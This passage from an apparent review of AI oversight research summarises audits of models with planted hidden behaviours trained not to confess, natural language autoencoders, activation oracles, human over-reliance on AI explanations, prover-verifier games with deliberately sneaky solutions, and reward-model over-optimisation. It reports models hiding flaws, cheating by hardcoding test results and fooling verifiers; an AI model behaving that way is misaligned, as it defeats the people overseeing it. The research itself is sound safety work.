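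In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a wider range of flaws. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from made-up documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalizes confessions directly.

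Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the target, and it finished each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The table gives the share of investigations in which at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts generated in bulk | 58.0% |
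| Writing the user's messages, with prompts generated in bulk | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of replies, with prompts generated in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on KTO-trained models. Activation oracles and one kind of steering worked best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall.

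SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. Without a tool, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 investigations of the model trained on documents with the weaker method. With SAE features about regulation and AI governance, it succeeded in 8. The agent got only a topic from the features, but it exposed the bias by asking about that topic. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, and 15 times each with two of the tools with bulk prompts.

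Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this by also showing a tool's outputs to a judge that knew the hidden behaviour and asking the judge whether they were strong evidence for it. They call the difference in performance the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes, two of which are that agents often neglect a tool and that a tool can distract them. Agents never used the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the investigations where they had it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without a tool, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries.

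The third cause is that agents can recognize evidence more easily than they can think of the right explanation for it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE listed features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Free text didn't always solve the problem. Petri's summaries plainly described how another model grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents misread this as sycophancy.

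The models also had a flaw that nobody had planted. A language model searched 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviours and reported, in free text, that some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. To measure how common this was, the researchers built a yes/no classifier, which flagged 20.3% of sampled transcripts, almost all from KTO-trained models. They traced the behaviour to a mistake in the training data, corrected the mistake, and reran the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The free-text search had also reported other strange behaviours, but they appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new samples.

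### Knowledge, hints and fabrications

Bazzani and Mossing built audit tasks from the behavior of an ordinary model with no planted flaw. Their tests of latent knowledge use 901 blog posts with known author ages, 996 dated book excerpts and 849 essays by students with known native languages. NLA descriptions helped Qwen3-8B more than the text did, but Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the descriptions.

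In the task about misleading hints, Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. The researchers kept 438 cases where the mark had caused the error and 438 where Qwen gave the same wrong answer without the mark. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also saw 48 labelled descriptions from other cases, so the NLA didn't have to state the cause outright. Even so, results stopped improving early in training.

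To test for fabrications, the researchers wrote 62 impossible clerical tasks, such as finding a citation with a broken search tool. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably made up the answer and didn't admit it. Opus then searched the NLA's descriptions for signs that Qwen represented the answer as fake, such as the phrase "mock license records". Honest transcripts triggered this test only about 1% of the time. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare NLA designs.

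They did compare several design changes on the other tasks. The standard NLA reads one layer, although information may be clearer in another. For six secret words, it did better when given an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. A version that reads 28 layers at once was better at finding these words and at noticing concepts added early in the model. This could make it less important to choose the right layer, which was a problem in the hidden-objective audit. However, the reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer, so the verbalizer is rewarded for useful information from other layers only if it helps rebuild that one.

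A second change gives the verbalizer a learned summary of earlier positions. The only clear improvement was in identifying a book's period. Another version trains on averages of up to 256 neighbouring activations. When reading such averages, it found both secret words and added concepts more often than an NLA without this training.

### Why rewarding accuracy can make text vague

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims directly. After 500 ordinary training steps, they trained for 50 more with an extra reward from Opus. It compared each description with the text before the activation and with several possible continuations, and gave the description a score s from 1 to 9. They added

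0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

to the reconstruction reward, which made accuracy responsible for about half the variation in the total. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially. Opus's vagueness rating for the descriptions rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, and the one clear loss was in noticing concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Combined with the multilayer input and the summary of earlier positions, this produced an NLA that beat the standard design on most tasks, but not on hints or authors' ages.

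They had previously penalized false claims throughout training, with worse results. The number of false claims fell, but apparently because the descriptions became vague and hedged. One source text announced an event run by a Korean language programme that would give out Cornell gift cards. The standard NLA described an event for Korean students but placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy wrote "likely university setting" and mentioned an activity involving language or culture, which is correct but would fit many other texts.

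A made-up scoring rule shows why this can happen. Suppose a specific claim earns 1 point if it is true and loses 2 if it is false, while a vague claim earns 0.1 and is almost always true. If a specific claim has a probability p of being true, its expected score is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2.

A specific claim's average score is higher than 0.1 only when p, the probability that the claim is true, is above 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that only about a quarter of specific NLA claims were true. At p = 0.25, a specific claim loses 1.25 points on average, so a verbalizer can raise its score immediately by making fewer specific claims, which is much easier than becoming accurate enough to get them right. The reconstruction reward should encourage specific claims, but probably only slightly, because Dingeto found that reconstruction depends mostly on the general subject.

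Here the tradeoff between expressive and checkable outputs appears within a single format. The description is still free text, but training for checkable accuracy has made it more like a broad label. A benchmark that measures only the share of true claims would show this as an improvement, while a separate specificity score, like the one Bauer and colleagues used for oracles, would show the loss of detail.

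### Oracles on tasks the text cannot solve

The researchers who found that activation oracles' answers were often too vague to check also tested the oracles on tasks that controlled for text inversion. In one task, Qwen3-32B worked on problems that either contained all the necessary information or lacked a key fact. Its reasoning in both cases included identical neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received activations from these phrases and had to say whether information was missing. It gave both cases the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing fact.

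In another task, the oracle had to explain why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were specific and correct. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. The oracle also had trouble telling whether a user's opinion had changed Qwen's answer, with an AUROC of 0.60 on only 20 prompts. A probe reached 0.77 on the examples it was trained on, so its performance on new examples would probably be lower.

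More limited answer formats gave better results. When the researchers offered four explanations for the change in reasoning, the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The oracle also detected when researchers pushed Qwen's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, before Qwen's writing visibly changed.

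Some tests couldn't show where the oracle's answers came from. The researchers asked it what information Qwen was withholding about topics that the Chinese government censors. But the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so the facts might already have been in its weights. It revealed them more readily when given no activations than when given them, which suggests that oracle training had weakened the model's censorship. An audit that counted the revealed facts as successes would have wrongly credited the oracle with reading them from the activations.

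### Predicting the effect of an edit

Planted flaws may be easier for these tools than flaws that arise naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours from ordinary models, mostly on real user prompts, and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of the function call `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in 1 of 30 responses after an agent renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

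The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change how often Gemma showed a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. An agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. The table shows the agents' AUROC.

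| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini much worse. Allowing more calls, reading more positions and spending a night optimizing the prompts didn't change the result for Opus. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either.

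The tools did influence the agents' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of claims where the edit mattered and 10% of claims where it didn't. Most of these changes were towards predicting no effect, so accuracy fell from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues examined why the NLA's output wasn't more useful. The output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 claims where the edit had an effect. A judge found weaker supporting clues for 47% of these claims and for 30% of claims where the edit had no effect. Almost all the information in these clues was already visible in the transcript, and adding them to Opus's predictions raised AUROC by 0.001.

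In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the NLA helped. Gemma had given a wrong explanation for a piece of code, and the descriptions repeated that explanation without mentioning anything else about the code's origin. The agent correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the explanation and would give it in other contexts.

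Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to detect because narrow fine-tuning often leaves something in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. When behaviour arises naturally, the cause is often a detail of the prompt, and a tool can mention that detail without showing that it caused the behaviour.

NLAs are commonly defended as a way for auditors to generate ideas, which they then check by other means. To test how much NLAs add, Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the original NLA paper to older Claude models, leaving out the causes. For every behaviour, the models named the NLA's explanation among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that thinking of a plausible cause is often easier than deciding which one is right. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers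 and may have included details that hinted at them.

The experiment is a limited test of oversight tools. Anyone who can edit the prompt can get the right answer without a tool, and a full investigation cost only about $2. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out behaviours without a clear cause, and they didn't let agents change activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. They see the result mainly as a warning about questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested influenced a model.

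They also used the data to train models to explain themselves, and the more checkable format worked better. Models trained to answer yes or no about whether an edit would change their behaviour improved on new prompts and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. Models trained to write free-text explanations helped weak models predict what would happen, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

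### Grading free-text findings

Audits that end in free text need a grader to decide whether the auditor found the flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 with a fixed rubric. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Opus agreed with them. Even agreement on all 22 would be compatible with an error rate of about 13%, and the true rate could be higher because they tuned the rubric on those same reports. They also added a rule that credited evidence from inside the model, because an earlier grader had given it too little weight. The rule is reasonable, but it helps reports that use an NLA more than reports that rely on searching documents.

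Grading errors can shrink a real difference between tools or create a false one. Suppose agents find the flaw in 60% of audits with a tool and 40% without it. A grader that rejects 10% of correct reports and accepts 10% of wrong ones would measure 58% and 42%, reducing the gap from 20 points to 16. Suppose instead that the tool makes no difference and both groups succeed 40% of the time. If the tool's vocabulary makes wrong reports sound convincing, the grader might accept 20% of them instead of 10%. It would then measure 48% with the tool and 42% without it.

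*AuditBench* counts an agent as successful if any one of its ten guesses is right. If each guess had a 3% chance of matching the hidden behaviour by luck, an agent that had learned nothing would succeed 26% of the time. Comparisons between tools are still meaningful because every agent gets ten guesses, but the success rates don't show how often an auditor would be right if allowed only one guess. An agent also gets no credit for finding a real problem that the original Llama model already had.

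A poorly chosen question can produce misleading grades even when the judge answers it correctly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* used a yes/no judge to decide whether each description was about the threat in a transcript. In one dataset, the model had instructions to protect an access code from attackers. Descriptions of a model following those instructions also satisfied the question, and the judge answered yes at 68% to 86% of positions.

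Secret-word tests avoid most of this because a program can search the description for the word. Karvonen and colleagues' method still needs a judge, but only to decide whether each response shows a particular behaviour. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the same yes/no question about responses from before and after the edit, so a tendency to say yes too often cannot by itself create a difference between them.

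## Studies of people checking AI judgements and explanations

Language models did most of the auditing in these exercises, but people often make the final decision about a flagged log or a finished audit. Researchers study how people use AI advice by giving them the same cases with different kinds of help. They mainly look for over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. People can also under-rely by rejecting advice that is right. A format that only makes advice more convincing reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

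### Explanations and acceptance of advice

In early experiments, people who saw an AI's advice with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people defer more to such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if they check nothing.

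Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, taking about 17 seconds each, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test, taking about a minute each. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

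On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding the explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out, leaving average accuracy unchanged even though people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. For example, if an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on its right answers makes up for a loss of five points on its wrong ones. For book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there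 were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to trust it less.

Accuracy did not improve significantly even when an expert chose the passages to highlight in some reviews. Yet on beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful with one expert-written format, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. Asking people who check AI judgements which format they find useful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

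### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people over-rely when checking isn't worth the effort. As a simplified version of their account, suppose the AI is wrong with probability q, a right answer is worth V to the person, and checking costs c in time and effort. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worthwhile when

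c < qV.

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worthwhile as long as the reviewer values the effort at less than 10 cents. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to half a cent. Reviewers would therefore check less as tools improve, even if the remaining errors were very harmful to someone else.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant looked at mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was wrong for about 20% of the mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

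Highlighting the path had no clear effect on over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. The written directions contained the same information, but participants had to trace them step by step, and the directions worked no better than just naming the exit. The format of a monitor's rationale would probably matter in the same way. A reviewer could quickly follow a link to the message that contains the edit, but would have to search for that message if given only a paragraph describing the edit.

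Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance, as did making the AI's errors more obvious. The 15 participants who saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall never accepted a wrong exit. They each saw about three wrong suggestions, or about 45 in total, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be as high as about 6%.

In these experiments, every wrong exit came with an impossible path, so anyone who checked the explanation could find the error. Real rationales can be consistent and plausible but still false, as many descriptions from natural language autoencoders are. The maze studies show that people use an easy check when they have one, but not that explanations usually provide one.

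Fok and Weld (2023) generalised this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to certificates in complexity theory. Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours, so that no connected points match, can take exponential time, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. A highlighted path likewise makes an answer easy to check. A list of the factors behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend does not, because nobody can use it to find out whether the defendant will reoffend.

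Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the teams also outperformed both without explanations. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, which may have influenced the classification. Verification can also be one-sided. In a maze, for example, a path that goes through a wall is a bad argument for an exit, but that exit might still be the right one.

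Their theory covers decisions about single cases, not debugging or auditing. They argue that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. This is reasonable for a reviewer deciding whether one log contains reward hacking, but not for a developer trying to predict a monitor's false alarms, as in the "hackathon" example.

### Critiques that find more bugs and invent more

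*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. Each critique quotes parts of a program and comments on each one, so a reader can see where to look and accept or reject the comments separately.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that there were known answers to check critiques against. People, ChatGPT and CriticGPT also wrote critiques of the same programs. Contractors then rated whether each critique mentioned the known bug, missed serious problems, or included invented bugs and trivial complaints, without knowing who had written it. Raters agreed more when they had a description of a real bug to compare the critiques with.

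The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented ones. OpenAI's method lets developers choose the balance. It generates 28 candidate critiques for a program and picks the one with the highest value of

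S + λn

where S is a reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it quotes, and λ sets how much length counts. A higher λ gives longer critiques, which find more real bugs and make more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for producing training data. It would depend on how long people take to reject a false comment and how much harm a missed bug does.

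Reviewers who edited a CriticGPT critique produced more thorough critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques. They often deleted comments but less often added any. They therefore mainly filtered the model's critiques, which removes false claims but cannot recover bugs the model missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of critiques, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some contractors may have believed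 false criticisms.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in reviews of research papers. In the study, 45 expert scientists assessed individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were unlike any the human reviewers made. However, the overlap between AI reviewers was 21.0%, compared with 3.1% between human reviewers, so adding more AI reviewers would bring in relatively few new points.

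### Solutions trained to be easy to check

Developers can train a model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of giving people a critique. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for getting the right final answer. The share of right answers rose, but the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with limited time judged them more slowly and less accurately.

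Their alternative is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores them. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write right solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

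The prover's reward depends on V′, the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for the same problem and role. If V′ is positive, the prover gets V′ for a solution that suits its role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, it gets −1, so a helpful prover is penalized even for a correct solution if the verifier doesn't score it above average.

In one sneaky solution, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. Everything after that follows correctly, so a reader has to redo the division to find the error.

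In the main test with people, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the game went on. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were right. But it solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

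The results for sneaky solutions are less reliable. Contractors seemed to find them harder to judge in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their accuracy. The paper calls the pilot potentially flawed. If the effect is real, solutions that fool a small verifier can also fool people.

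The game worked poorly when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The game also needs problems with known answers, such as school maths. The time limit suits a test of how easy solutions are to check, but an auditor with an hour and a calculator might do well even with the less readable solutions.

### Evidence without a verdict

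Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made the most direct comparison of formats in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific, without selecting for fact-checking skill. Specially trained raters supplied the ground truth.

The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could show or hide each of these parts. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each condition.

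Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and unassisted people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers focused on these, since a developer could let the AI decide the rest. The table gives participants' accuracy on the 280.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
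| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures. With the full explanation, participants did very well when the assistant was right, but much worse than with no help when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They were copied word for word from web pages, and participants could draw their own conclusions from them.

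These results show that giving reasons is not always better than giving only a verdict, contrary to a common assumption. Reasons helped people agree with correct verdicts but also made wrong ones more convincing. When the assistant was wrong, a verdict alone did not significantly lower people's accuracy, but adding the quotations and reasoning did, as did adding a confidence score.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations improve overall accuracy. The improvement (p = 0.023) was the only significant result among nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If none of the formats had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still appear significant about 37% of the time. Quotations and the full explanation did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

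Another group saw two explanations that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. This avoided over-reliance, but participants were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. In the debates that complexity theorists study, the judge has to check only one disputed step.

Paying people more had less effect than in the mazes. Participants offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy still over-relied on the full explanation. A motivated person can easily follow a highlighted path, but checking a fact may require a new search and some judgement about which websites to trust.

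All nine forms of help slowed participants down, and search results alone slowed them the most. Quotations made checking more thorough but did not speed it up. In a follow-up experiment, people with quotations rated about 15 sentences an hour.

The benefit also shrank with practice. In a later round, which included people with more fact-checking experience, accuracy without assistance on the 280 sentences rose to 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

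The confidence score was more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. Accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and using a majority vote of unassisted people for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Giving people quotations raised this to 91.3%, but many of those who received them had more practice than the unassisted group. In the later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them, so nearly all the gain came from dividing the work between the AI and people.

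### Long records of an agent's work

People checking an agent's log can miss errors even when the whole record is available. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people reviewing an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large consequences. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence could make people less likely to recheck their judgements.

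Showing more of a model's reasoning may not help people check it. In a small preliminary study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants found long chains of thought repetitive and hard to follow. Some checked individual steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

Reviewers also have to know which check would reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct output, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. They ran generic checks that could not expose the problem, or misread evidence that did. In the invoice example, rerunning the edited test would also fail to expose the problem. A report could help if it named the correct test file to compare.

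### Expert reviewers

The participants in the review, maze and fact-checking experiments were online workers with little or no specialist training. The review experiment used a small language model from 2019, the maze experiment used a simulated AI, and the fact-checking experiment used Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's two studies used paid contractors and models from the GPT-4 family. Expert auditors usually have more time and would probably recognize some of the false explanations that fooled these participants. But current models write more convincing explanations about harder problems, so the figures may not apply to experts using today's tools.

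Medical trials suggest that AI advice and explanations can mislead experts too. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. The evidence on overall benefit is mixed. In one trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI help improved diagnosis, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but physicians using it did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also reports both benefit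 and harm.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded pathology experts' judgements before and after they saw an AI's advice. The experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not change how often they switched to a wrong answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study reports the 38 harmful switches as a rate of about 7%. That is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted was higher than 7%.

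## What happens to each format when a model is trained against it

Most tests of oversight tools use ordinary outputs, but training a model against a tool reinforces whatever outputs the tool rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand and scores the rest correctly, so it is 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen answers. If a developer generates 1,000 answers to a request and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the pool contains at least one overrated answer (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it does, and overrated answers outscore good ones, the developer will keep a bad answer. Selecting by score favors the reward model's rare errors, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning strengthens this effect because each rewarded mistake becomes more likely in the next round.

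### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model against the proxies. As the proxy score increased, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

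They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far a model's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

when they picked the best of n answers, and

R = d(α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning. Here α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the proxy's errors catch up. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so quality would peak at about 150 answers, and choosing from a larger pool would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for pools of up to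 60,000.

Simple random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average. True quality would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. For it to fall, the errors must either follow a non-normal distribution or be concentrated in the kinds of answer that optimisation reaches.

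Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws* used GPT-3 series models, so its coefficients are of little use for predicting how current systems behave, but the curve has reappeared in newer work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have also found it in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

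### Perturbation tests of reward models

Developers can look for a reward model's weak spots before training by making small changes to its inputs. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests ten kinds of realistic change, including typos in the request and differences in how an answer is presented. For each pair of answers, it computes the reward model's confidence in the preferred one before and after the change. If confidence falls from 90% to 70%, the reward model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy is the same, but the difference between the two rewards has shrunk from 2.2 to 0.8.

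With Δ as the fall in confidence for each pair, the audit computes an effect size e and a test statistic t from N pairs:

e = mean(Δ) / sd(Δ), t = e√N

A reward model fails only if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size, e, exceeds a margin the user chooses. The margin is needed because with 10,000 pairs, even a negligible effect of 0.03 is significant, with a t of 3. The audit also corrects for running ten tests at once.

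Zang and colleagues report that the weaknesses they measure affect the models trained with these rewards. But their audit, like the paraphrase tests of natural language autoencoders, covers only changes the testers thought of, and training can produce others.

Training also moves a model towards answers unlike those its reward model learned from. *GRAM* (2025) found that discriminative reward models did better on familiar data and generative ones on unfamiliar data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that discriminative models in particular have trouble with unfamiliar problems. It warns that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not predict how useful it is in training.

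### Judges that explain their scores

Generative judges have sometimes resisted reward hacking better than scalar ones. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model to hold empathetic conversations. Training with a scalar reward model led to severe reward hacking, while training with a generative one stayed stable. However, comparing answers with a reference answer and giving a yes/no reward also made the reward more robust. The reference answer gives the judge something to check against, and the yes/no reward makes the judge's output less expressive.

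*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that only give a score. The open model gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges of both kinds learned to reproduce these scores, and afterwards the two kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally.

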